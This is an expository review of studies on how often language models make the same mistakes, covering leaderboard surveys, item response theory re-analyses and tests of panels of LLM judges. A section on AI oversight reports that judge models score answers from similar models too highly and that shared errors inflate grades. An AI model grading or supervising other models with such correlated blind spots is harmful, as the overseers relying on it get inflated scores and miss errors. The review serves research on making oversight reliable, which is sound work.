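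On Helm, accuracy made far more difference to a pair's agreement than sharing a developer. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or an architecture made slightly more difference than accuracy, and models of similar size also agreed more often. The regressions explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. Their standard errors are tiny but probably understate the uncertainty, because each of the 349 models appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

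On Hugging Face, whether more accurate models agree more often also depends on how agreement is measured. When Kim and colleagues counted agreement on all questions that at least one model got wrong, the predicted rate was 26% both for two models one standard deviation above average accuracy and for two models one standard deviation below. On Helm, the more accurate pair was still predicted to agree more often (32% versus 23%).

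Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them (99.87%). Even two closely related Llama models from Meta, one of which also processes images, agreed on only 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links text-unicorn and Palmyra. Such close agreement would be extraordinary between separately trained models, but the answers alone are not enough to tell whether the two share a base model or the leaderboard's records contain a mistake. Either way, a designer who chose these two for their different developers would have gained almost nothing by adding the second.

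### Twenty models reading résumés

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate from 1 to 10 how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 combinations. They rated 450 of these by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different developers, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Sharing a developer added a statistically insignificant 0.02.

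The human ratings may account for part of this correlation. Each model's error is its score minus the human rating, so anything idiosyncratic in a rating enters both models' errors and would make them correlate even if the models had nothing in common.

To show how this similarity could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each rank the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰ chance of getting no interview, or about 0.3%. With the models' actual rankings, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of these applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any competent firm would reject, so the gap does not measure shared error alone.

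In a simulated labour market where each firm could hire only one person, firms recruited the best-qualified applicants most reliably when they used the latest model from each developer. These models were more correlated than a random selection but also more accurate, so choosing less correlated models did not necessarily help the firms.

### Similarity among more capable models

Goel and colleagues also examined the link between accuracy and similarity by dividing 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five accuracy groups. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to these peers, both on MMLU-Pro, where the trend held in all 14 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

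Goel and colleagues also found the trend when they used only the models' top choices, so more confident probabilities alone do not explain it. They did not find it with Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the probabilities directly but does not adjust for accuracy.

The two surveys are only partly independent evidence, because both take many of their models and questions from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Helm provides more independent evidence. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the surveys do not show that the trend continues among the much stronger models of late 2026.

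Faults in the tests could produce a similar trend. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong on all of them, whatever its overall score. These questions account for 6% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 50%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%. Two strong models that both know the right answers would therefore appear to share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues mention the related possibility that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and attract mainly the better models.

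Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explains the trend by grouping questions according to how many models got them right. Average similarity was nearly the same in all groups, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty is not an important confounder. The check would not detect wrong options that strong models tend to choose and weak ones don't, because it places questions on a single scale of difficulty.

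### Consequences for AI oversight

Goel and colleagues use "AI oversight" for both letting language models grade other models' answers and training models on labels that other models produce. Similarity between the models could undermine these practices.

The grading experiment used nine judges and 39 models. The models answered the same 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

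This preference extended beyond models from the judge's own family. The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation arose because accurate models are more similar to good judges and also deserve higher scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

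Shared errors can inflate scores even if a judge has no preference for any kind of answer. Suppose a judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own. The score it gives to a model then differs from the model's true accuracy by

P(both choose the same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

If a judge's answers serve as the key, a model can gain points by sharing the judge's errors and lose points by being right where the judge is wrong. For example, if the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model on 50, and the model repeats the judge's wrong answer on 12 questions but correctly answers two that the judge gets wrong, it scores 60 instead of 50. A model more accurate than the judge tends to lose more points than it gains. When Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the key on both leaderboards, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from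 the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

In the training experiments, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, from which a larger model learned. On average over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%. The gain was greater when the two models had been less similar beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the models' accuracy.

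Goel and colleagues attribute part of this gain to knowledge only the small model had. To test this, they trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels. On questions that this copy got wrong and the small model got right, the larger model trained on the small model's labels was right 42% of the time. When both the copy and the small model were wrong, it was right about 12% of the time. This comparison is better evidence than the correlation with similarity, because similarity varied mainly from task to task, and tasks differ in many other ways that could affect the gain.

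These results give a reason to choose a dissimilar overseer, but they do not prove that making a given overseer less similar would improve its work. Goel and colleagues point out that proving this would require changing a model's similarity without changing its capability.

### Developer, architecture and training data

Models from one developer often share much of their training text, architecture and later fine-tuning, so comparing same-developer pairs with other pairs does not separate the effects these might have on shared errors. Comparing pairs by architecture has a similar problem. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many models that individuals fine-tuned from a developer's base model, so two models with the same architecture may also share most of their trained weights.

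The comparison may also miss much of the influence of training data. Different companies train on overlapping collections of web text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. This can raise agreement between models from different developers as well as between models from the same developer. A regression that compares these two kinds of pair measures only the extra agreement between models from the same developer, so the coefficient for sharing a developer could be small even if shared data has a large effect.

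Goel and colleagues come closest to separating these influences with two 7-billion-parameter Falcon models from one developer. One is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and the other uses Mamba, an alternative architecture. They compared both with transformers from the Llama and Mistral families, chosen so that their accuracy was within five points of the Mamba model's. Base models have only the initial training on large amounts of text, while instruction-tuned models have further training to follow requests. The CAPA values were:

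| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons are the most similar pair despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But among the instruction-tuned models, the Falcon transformer is more similar to other developers' transformers than to the Falcon Mamba model, which suggests the opposite. The comparison includes only one base and one instruction-tuned Mamba model, so it cannot settle the question.

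Instruction tuning raised similarity in every row, and similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues think this may be because developers use similar instruction datasets. But tuning can also raise CAPA between models that already prefer the same options, by making each model put more probability on its preferred option.

To identify training data as a cause, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their data and compare their shared errors with those of models that differ only in random seed or architecture. The leaderboard surveys instead compare finished models, in which all these factors vary together.

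### Predicting shared errors from unrelated answers

If developer labels are poor guides, a designer might compare the models' behaviour directly. Tieman and Markou tested whether similarity in two models' writing predicts how often they make the same mistakes. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They used a file compressor to measure how different two models' answers were.

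A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its regularities. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and xy the two texts joined end to end. The compression distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If each text compresses to 400 bytes and the two together to 600, the distance is 0.5. The final measure takes three more steps:

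1. **Shuffling.** Tieman and Markou put the bytes of every answer in random order, 20 times over, and compute the distances again. Shuffling preserves an answer's length and characters but destroys its structure.
2. **Subtracting.** For each prompt, they use the shuffled distances to predict the real ones and keep the difference between prediction and result.
3. **Averaging.** They average these differences over the 100 prompts. A high value means that two models' answers differ in structure more than their length and characters would suggest.

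They then gave the models ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question, and measured how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer. Pairs with a greater compression distance shared wrong answers less often. After controls for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their open-ended answers, the mean rank correlation between distance and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the intervals for six included zero.

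This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. Without the controls, the chance-adjusted rate of shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 in the 20% of model pairs with the lowest compression distance and 0.086 in the 20% with the highest. Even structurally different models therefore shared more wrong answers than the chance baseline predicted.

The result also depends on analytical choices. With two stronger methods for comparing meaning, the correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. Without any control for meaning, it was −0.148 with the main compressor but only −0.052 with gzip, with an interval that included zero. Before the shuffling step, the association was reversed, with more distant pairs by compression sharing slightly more wrong answers. Tieman and Markou have a good reason for the step, since length and choice of characters may reflect formatting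 habits unrelated to solving problems. A test on a new set of models would still be valuable.

The correlation strengthened to −0.257 when Tieman and Markou removed each model's typical level from both the distances and the shared errors, so the association does not arise only because some models are unusual in general. It also held, at −0.141, on questions both models got wrong, with a baseline that allows for each question's tempting options. Shared difficulty alone would not explain this second result. The distance can predict shared errors, but it does not show why two models write alike, so it does not identify training data or anything else as the cause of those errors.

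The measure is useful to designers if it helps them choose a panel. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models for diversity and took the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more correct answers (72.4 compared with 71.6). On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

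The improvement is modest and depends on the voting rule, but a designer could get it without labelled questions from the task. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. Groups chosen for differences in meaning also made fewer errors under majority vote, but the reduction was smaller.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

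Panels often combine whatever strong and weak models are available, and the errors of such a panel can be far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 four-option questions, without internet access. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was also less accurate than each of the next three models. If the models had erred independently with the same accuracies, a majority would have been right on about 98% of questions.

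The results differ even more from what independence predicts on questions that all 15 models got right or all got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, multiplying their accuracies would give about a 1% chance that all are right on a question, but all were right on 31.1%. Multiplying their error rates would give a chance of about three in ten billion that all are wrong, but all were wrong on five of the 305 questions.

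Some of these failures originated in the questions. One of the five questions asked about a resolution whose text the models did not receive, the study classes another as ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid in favour of a concrete answer. Training the models on different data could not have prevented all of these joint failures.

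The 87% agreement among models that missed the same question is harder to interpret. If this figure is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would make it fairly high. The share is 100% when only one model is wrong, and it averages 67% when two models choose at random among three wrong options. The majority vote's failure is therefore clearer evidence of shared error.

The study also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The groups matched accuracy more closely than developer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study takes this as a sign that shared answers reflect shared competence more than shared training. But it used raw agreement, and independent models with the same accuracies would show much of this pattern. Gemini and Claude Opus, with accuracies of 0.905 and 0.869, would agree on about 79% of questions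 by chance, and the two weakest models on about 40%. The grouping is therefore weak evidence on whether models from one developer make the same mistakes.

On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a designer could use this only with a way to check answers, such as looking up the relevant statute. Relying on Gemini alone would be simpler, but a designer would need questions with known answers to find out that it was the best model.

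## Re-analyses that change what counts as independent

The leaderboard surveys found that models agree more often than their accuracies predict, but the surveys' baselines treated all questions as equally hard. Jo and colleagues re-analysed the same two leaderboards with a baseline that also allows for question difficulty, and most of the excess agreement disappeared. They then showed that this result could mean either that the models share few errors or that they share so many that the errors look like question difficulty.

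### Ability and difficulty

Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty with item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It uses a single table of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question. When language models take the test, the probability that model j is right on item i is

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%. The model's ability is θⱼ. The number dᵢ represents difficulty, although a higher value makes the item easier. The item's discrimination, aᵢ, determines how strongly success depends on ability. For example:

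| Item | Ability 1 | Ability 0 | Ability −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (a = 1, d = 0) | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Harder (a = 1, d = −1) | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| More discriminating (a = 2, d = 0) | 98% | 50% | 2% |

The theory assumes that answers are independent once abilities and item parameters are fixed, which psychologists call local independence.

Jo and colleagues fit the model by starting from provisional values and repeatedly adjusting them all to make the recorded answers more probable. A penalty on large values keeps the estimates finite, since an item that every model gets right would otherwise appear infinitely easy. The procedure uses no outside information about difficulty, so an item counts as hard only because the models in the data tend to get it wrong.

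### Residual correlations

A residual is the difference between a result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the fitted probability of being right. If a model has a 16% chance of getting an item right, its residual is 0.84 if it succeeds and −0.16 if it fails. Jo and colleagues subtract each model's average residual from its residuals, then correlate two models' residuals across items. A positive correlation means the two succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the item parameters predict.

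The error correlation φ is a special case in which the predicted probability for every item is the model's overall accuracy. In the easy-and-hard example, φ is 0.27, but the residual correlation is zero if the fitted probabilities are 90% on easy items and 40% on hard ones.

For multiple-choice tests, Jo and colleagues count each option as a separate item, so Helm's 14,042 four-option questions become 56,168 items. A model gets an item right by choosing the correct option or avoiding a wrong one. A tempting wrong option then has its own difficulty, and models that all choose it no longer appear to agree too much. This corrects a weakness of the earlier baselines, which treated all wrong options as equally attractive, but it would also hide a misconception that most of the models had learned from the same text.

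### How much agreement difficulty explains

Jo and colleagues applied four baselines to 72 models on Helm and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two came from the earlier surveys. One was the rate at which wrong answers would coincide by chance, from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, and the other was the chance-adjusted measure CAPA. The remaining two were item response models, one with the same difficulty for every item and one with a separate difficulty for each.

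The models appeared strongly correlated under the first three baselines. When each item had its own difficulty, the correlations were much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. The two item response models differ only in how they treat difficulty, so comparing them shows the effect of adding difficulty. The result was similar when Jo and colleagues counted whole questions as items instead of single options.

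The slightly negative values can arise from the fit itself, so they do not show that models compensate for each other's weaknesses. The fit sets each item's difficulty from the models' own results, so the residuals on an item roughly cancel out across the pool. If one model does better than predicted, the others must on average do slightly worse. For m equally accurate and independent models, this produces an average correlation of about −1/(m − 1), or −0.014 for 72 models.

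The finding may seem to contradict a check by Goel and colleagues, who grouped questions by difficulty and found nearly the same CAPA in each group. One likely reason is that a tempting wrong option can raise CAPA even among questions of equal difficulty. Jo and colleagues either give that option its own difficulty or, when they analyse whole questions, ignore which wrong option a model chose.

A smaller working paper, Zinner's *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026), reports a similar drop, from a median CAPA of 0.498 between models to a median residual correlation of −0.018 after fitting difficulty and discrimination. The two figures are on different scales, and Zinner has not released the individual answers needed to check them.

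These results change the explanation for joint errors but not how often they happen. A panel's majority vote is wrong on any item that most members get wrong, whether an analyst attributes the errors to difficulty or to shared training. In the easy-and-hard example, the residual correlation is zero, yet the accuracy of a very large group still tends to 50%. A designer needs the unadjusted joint error rates to predict how accurate a panel's vote will be. Residual correlations are more useful for deciding whether choosing different models might help.

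### How similar models hide their shared errors

If question difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers, the choice of models affects the result. Jo and colleagues tested this by fitting the same item response model to different pools of language models. They started with only the OpenAI models on HELM, which probably have similar architectures and training data. The residual correlations among these models looked like noise. As they added models from other developers, the estimated correlations among the OpenAI models rose, although the OpenAI models' answers had not changed.

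Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with classifiers they had trained themselves. The classifiers predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The pool had 40 random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, 15 small neural networks and two logistic regressions. When analyzed without the other models, the random forests appeared uncorrelated, even though they all used the same method. Their correlations emerged as the researchers added the logistic regressions, then the neural networks, and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded or failed at random.

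A simpler null model, which fits one success rate per question for all models, shows how shared errors can go undetected. Suppose the pool contains only five exact copies of a model that answers 70% of questions correctly. The fitted success rate is then 100% on the questions they get right and 0% on the others. Every residual is zero, so the residuals show no dependence even though the copies make exactly the same errors.

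If we add five models that are also right 70% of the time but err independently of the copies and of each other, the fitted success rate averages 35% on questions the copies miss and 85% on those they get right. All five copies now do worse than predicted on the same questions and better than predicted on the others, so their residual correlation is 1.

In this larger pool, the residual correlation between a copy and any of the added models is about −0.52, even though their errors are independent. Residual correlations therefore describe how models differ from the rest of the pool, and an analyst who treated −0.52 as the correlation between two models' errors would overestimate how well they complement each other.

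A more varied pool does not always give a better estimate of item difficulty. Some people's incomes are hard to predict from census data with any method, and good classifiers will tend to make the same errors about them. The artificial models fail equally often on every item, so adding them makes hard items look easier than they are for real models. Suppose half the agents in a large pool come from the easy-and-hard example and the other half are right 65% of the time on every item. The simple null model would give easy items a success rate of 77.5% and hard ones 52.5%. The original agents would then have a residual correlation of about 0.09, although they are independent given the item.

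Jo and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the fitted parameters are stable. Let h measure how much the fitted items and models vary in the direction in which they vary least. If another set of parameters near the best fit gives predictions within a small distance ε of it, the parameters themselves can differ from the best fit by at most

C × ε / √h

where C is a constant. The bound ignores changes of scale or rotation that leave every prediction the same. It is twice as wide when h is a quarter as large, so a more varied pool narrows the range of parameters that fit the data about equally well. The theorem does not guarantee that the null model is right, however, and a stable estimate can still attribute shared errors to difficulty.

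The low correlations on Helm could therefore mean that its models share few errors beyond those explained by difficulty, or that the models are too similar for the fit to detect the errors they share. Jo and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible because, they write, Helm contains only closed models. But their description of the data also lists open-weight models, so their reason for thinking the pool lacks variety is weak.

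### Why a rich enough null model explains everything

An analyst can remove any remaining correlation by adding enough hidden variables. In the extreme case, described in the first section, the hidden variable is the complete list of which models are right on an item, and the null model can reproduce any data exactly.

Jo and colleagues describe the less extreme cases as a ladder of null models, in which each null model includes the one below it as a special case. In one such ladder, each language model has several abilities instead of one, and each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. Moving up the ladder can never worsen the best possible fit. If the null models eventually match the true distribution of answers, the residual covariance between any two language models must approach zero.

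The proof compares the true distribution with the best-fitting null model. The average product of two models' residuals always lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is 0 under the null model. Its expected value under the true distribution therefore has absolute value at most twice the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. As this distance shrinks to zero, so does the expected product.

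As the theorem predicts, the residual correlations fell towards zero when Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities from 1 to 64 on both leaderboards. This is expected on Helm, where 64 abilities are almost enough to give each of the 72 models its own. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies similar methods to students' grades, also notes that most pairs of courses appear independent once a model explains much of the variation.

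Whether these models are independent therefore depends on the null model (as in the easy-and-hard example) and the population (as with the OpenAI models), so the question can't be answered until the analyst specifies both.

Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture, their term for excess agreement between models, is inherently subjective. The subjectivity is in how much agreement counts as excess, because that depends on the choice of null model. How often two models are both wrong on a given set of questions can be counted directly and is the same under any null model.

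### What a second ability revealed

Jo and colleagues fitted two abilities per model and plotted them to find out which structure a richer null model was accounting for. On Helm, the models lay close to a single line that followed their overall accuracy, so one ability is enough to describe them. This does not settle whether the models share errors, because a pool with too little variety could produce the same pattern.

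The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. The clusters appeared to match who contributed the models and which model family or development process they came from. An analysis of accuracy by question type did not support the explanation that the second ability represented a difference in skill, such as one cluster being better at mathematics and the other at reading.

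Jo and colleagues reject the two-ability model as a baseline for the Hugging Face data because it would treat common origin as an ordinary ability and so remove some of the shared error that an analyst is trying to detect. They conclude that some monoculture exists among these models, which fits the earlier finding that Hugging Face models with the same developer or base architecture choose the same wrong answers more often. But the evidence that the clusters match the models' origins comes mainly from inspecting plots. It would be more convincing if someone predicted the clusters of new models from their origins and checked the results.

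### Testing residuals against simulated values

Even with a settled null model, an analyst has to decide how large a residual correlation must be to count as evidence of dependence. Test designers have studied this problem since 1984, when Wendy Yen proposed Q3, the residual correlation between two questions across many test takers. *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, in the manual for the test-analysis program Winsteps, notes that the same method can compare pairs of people. Jo and colleagues use it to compare pairs of language models.

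Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found that researchers used cut-offs anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, often without justification. They recommend calculating a cut-off for each dataset by simulation:

1. Fit the null model to the real data.
2. Use the fitted parameters to generate many artificial datasets, in which answers are independent by construction.
3. Fit the null model again to each artificial dataset and record the largest residual correlation.
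4. Compare the largest correlation in the real data with these simulated values.

Christensen and colleagues applied the method to teachers' ratings of hyperactive and impulsive behaviour in 566 Danish schoolchildren. The nine questions had an average residual correlation of −0.12, close to the −1/8 that the fitting procedure alone would produce. The largest correlation was 0.34, between "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn". In 10,000 simulated datasets, the largest correlation exceeded 0.24 only 1% of the time, so they rejected independence.

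The cut-off depends on how the analyst chose the pair. At the 5% level, it was 0.19 for the largest correlation among all 36 pairs but only 0.05 to 0.07 for a single pair chosen in advance. Helm's 72 models form 2,556 pairs, so an analyst who looks for the most similar pair needs a cut-off for the largest correlation. Cut-offs also fall as the number of test takers grows. When the method compares models, thousands of benchmark questions replace the test takers, so even a trivial flaw in the null model can produce a statistically significant result. The size of the correlation then matters more than its significance.

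Simulation can also reverse the interpretation of a result. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had a language model judge 48 responses to each prompt against a list of criteria, and tested whether its verdicts on different criteria were independent given a response's overall quality. To avoid the negative bias in Q3, they estimated quality from all the criteria except the two being compared. Any error in that estimate pushes both residuals in the same direction, which makes their correlation positive.

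The average residual correlation over four datasets was 0.045, which was not evidence of dependence because simulated independent verdicts gave 0.061. However, about 14% of individual pairs of criteria had a correlation outside the range that contained 95% of the simulated values. The positive dependence was concentrated in criteria that partly repeated each other. Among pairs with similar wording, 18.5% had unusually high correlations, compared with 11.2% in the simulations. Among pairs with dissimilar wording, the rate was 3.7% in both.

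Rejecting independence shows that some part of the null model is wrong, but not which part. Christensen and colleagues distinguish two causes of dependence. One answer may determine another, as when anyone who can walk several miles can walk one, or the test may measure more than one ability. Among language models, the first might be a model that has learned to imitate another's answers, and the second might be two models that are both strong in law. The formula for success may also be wrong, because it allows a weak model's chance of answering correctly to fall almost to zero, although random guessing among four options gives 25%.

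Failing to reject independence does not prove it. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* calls Q3 a necessary but not sufficient check. The statistic compares only two columns of residuals at a time, so it would miss a pattern such as the number of wrong agents always being even.

It also matters whether the comparison is between questions or between models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applied Q3 to pairs of benchmark questions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the average Q3 was 0.004, and only about 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20 after an adjustment for the average. This supports treating the questions as separate measurements of ability, but it does not show that the models err independently. If a group of models shares errors, the questions it does unexpectedly badly on correlate positively with each other and negatively with those it does unexpectedly well on, so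 the average can stay near zero.

### Counting outcomes directly

An analyst can sometimes avoid the dispute over null models by counting the outcome that matters. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested two concerns about institutions that use language models to make decisions about people. If the models behave almost like a single model, a person may be rejected everywhere. If equally accurate models often disagree, the outcome may depend arbitrarily on which one an institution chose.

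One study compared 50 models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt and found some support for both concerns. The models were similar, but people were rarely excluded systematically. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

These results do not conflict with the résumé simulation by Kim and colleagues, though they seem more reassuring. In that simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms, but each firm rejected three-quarters of its applicants. A person's risk of being rejected everywhere depends on how selective the institutions are as well as on how similar their models are.

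*Monoculture and Multiplicity* compares only models within five percentage points of the best model's accuracy, according to socialfoundations' code page for the study. This restriction is sensible for studying exclusion, since institutions would presumably choose accurate models, but it also limits how much the models can disagree. Two models that are each right on at least 80% of yes-or-no cases can differ on at most 40% of them. Such a pool would be less suitable for estimating difficulty, which requires more varied models.

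### A procedure for choosing the baseline

Jo and colleagues turn their findings into guidelines for anyone who measures excess agreement:

1. **Choose the models and questions, and justify the choice.** The models should come from varied contributors and architectures, and the questions should cover all the skills the benchmark is meant to test.
2. **Choose a set of reasonable null models.** The analyst decides, from theory and before looking for a good fit, which kinds of agreement the null model may explain away. These might include agreement due to ability, difficulty or shared training. The analyst also decides how detailed and flexible the null model should be.
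3. **Compare the results.** If the conclusion is the same under every reasonable null model, Jo and colleagues consider it defensible.
4. **Explain any differences.** If the conclusion changes, the analyst looks for interpretable structure in the data, as Jo and colleagues did when they compared the Hugging Face clusters with question types and model origins.

Null models fitted to the same narrow pool may all misattribute the same shared errors to difficulty, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Repeating the comparison with different pools, as in the OpenAI experiment, would help show whether this has happened.

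The right null model also depends on the decision it will inform. A designer choosing models for a panel usually cannot make the questions easier, but can replace one of two models that share a base model. The null model should then include question difficulty but leave out shared ancestry, so that any errors due to ancestry show up in the residuals.

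## Tests of judge panels, with and without correct answers

Designers use a panel of judges because they expect each extra verdict to add evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how much the verdicts of one panel added, using checks that anyone with labelled items can repeat. Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can prove, without labels, that two models share errors, but this method misses many shared errors.

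### Nine judges and a hundred annotators

For each item, Kohli's judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. The 1,000 items included equal numbers with low, moderate and high annotator disagreement. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

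The error correlations among the 36 pairs of judges range from 0.161 to 0.603, with a mean of 0.391. The nine-judge panel is therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes by the formula for effective votes. Resampling the items gives a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31, which reflects uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of judges.

Kohli checked this figure with a method that uses the whole table of correlations instead of their mean. The table's largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance that a weighted sum of the nine standardised error indicators can have when the squared weights add up to 1. It would be 1 for uncorrelated errors and 9 for identical ones. Here it was 4.17, which gives 9/4.17 = 2.16 votes. Kohli takes the close match as a sign that the correlations are similar enough for their mean to represent them, but the two methods can also match when the correlations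 differ widely. For three sets of three exact copies, with no correlation between sets, both methods give exactly 3 votes, although every correlation is either 0 or 1.

### A simulated independent panel

To translate the correlation into lost accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges resemble the real ones but err independently:

1. Divide the items into three bands by how much the annotators disagreed.
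2. For each judge and band, count how often the judge gives each label when the correct label is "implies", "contradicts" or "neither".
3. For each item, draw nine votes independently at these rates and take the majority.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times per item and record how often the majority is right.

The simulated judges keep the real judges' error rates, their preferences for particular labels and their tendency to do worse on items that divide people. Their majority was right on about 94% of items, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. When Kohli estimated the rates on half the items and made predictions for the other half, the gap between the simulated and real panels was 21.9 points instead of 22.0, so overfitting does not explain it.

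All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If they had erred independently, the expected number would be less than one. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of these, although a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges would almost never be wrong. Skipping human review whenever the panel is unanimous would therefore miss an error on about one in eleven of those items.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI uses the same three labels as the main dataset, MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some events, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two answers.

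| Dataset | Effective votes | Real panel | Best judge | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge slightly favours that judge, because Kohli used the same results to identify it. Changing the prompt's wording, the label order or the temperature left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

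### Shuffling errors within bands

A permutation test measures how much correlation the three bands can produce by themselves. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors separately within each band, which preserves the judge's error rate there but breaks any link between judges on particular items. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation averaged 0.060 and never came close to 0.391. The 0.060 remains because the judges all tend to err more in the band with the most disagreement.

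The judges were also dependent given the correct label. Among items with the same label, the panel was worth between 1.85 and 2.40 votes.

Kohli concludes that shared item difficulty alone cannot explain the correlation. But the test measures difficulty only by three broad bands of human disagreement, so it does not rule out the effect of differences in difficulty within a band. Suppose nine agents from the easy-and-hard example take both tests, and hard items are equally common in every band. Although these agents are independent given the item, shuffling would reduce their correlation from 0.27 to about zero. Their real majority would be right on 63.3% of items, almost 20 points below the simulated panel's 82.8%.

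Independence given the item is almost trivially true of Kohli's panel too, because the judges answered at temperature zero and each one's answer to a particular item hardly varies. The results reject independence given the correct label and the band of human disagreement, which is a different claim.

Even people who answer separately are normally worth well under one vote each, because of the items themselves. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the human answers to each item. These draws are independent given the item by construction, but on the three language inference datasets they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The judges were worth fewer, at 2.2 to 2.5 votes, which Kohli reads as a deficit specific to language models.

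### Two meanings of difficulty

Kohli calculates that human disagreement explains only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. With ten bands instead of three, the figure is 13.5% on MNLI and as high as about a third on the other datasets. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' own answers and found that it accounts for most of the excess agreement on two leaderboards. The two studies differ in their models and tasks, and also in what they mean by "difficulty".

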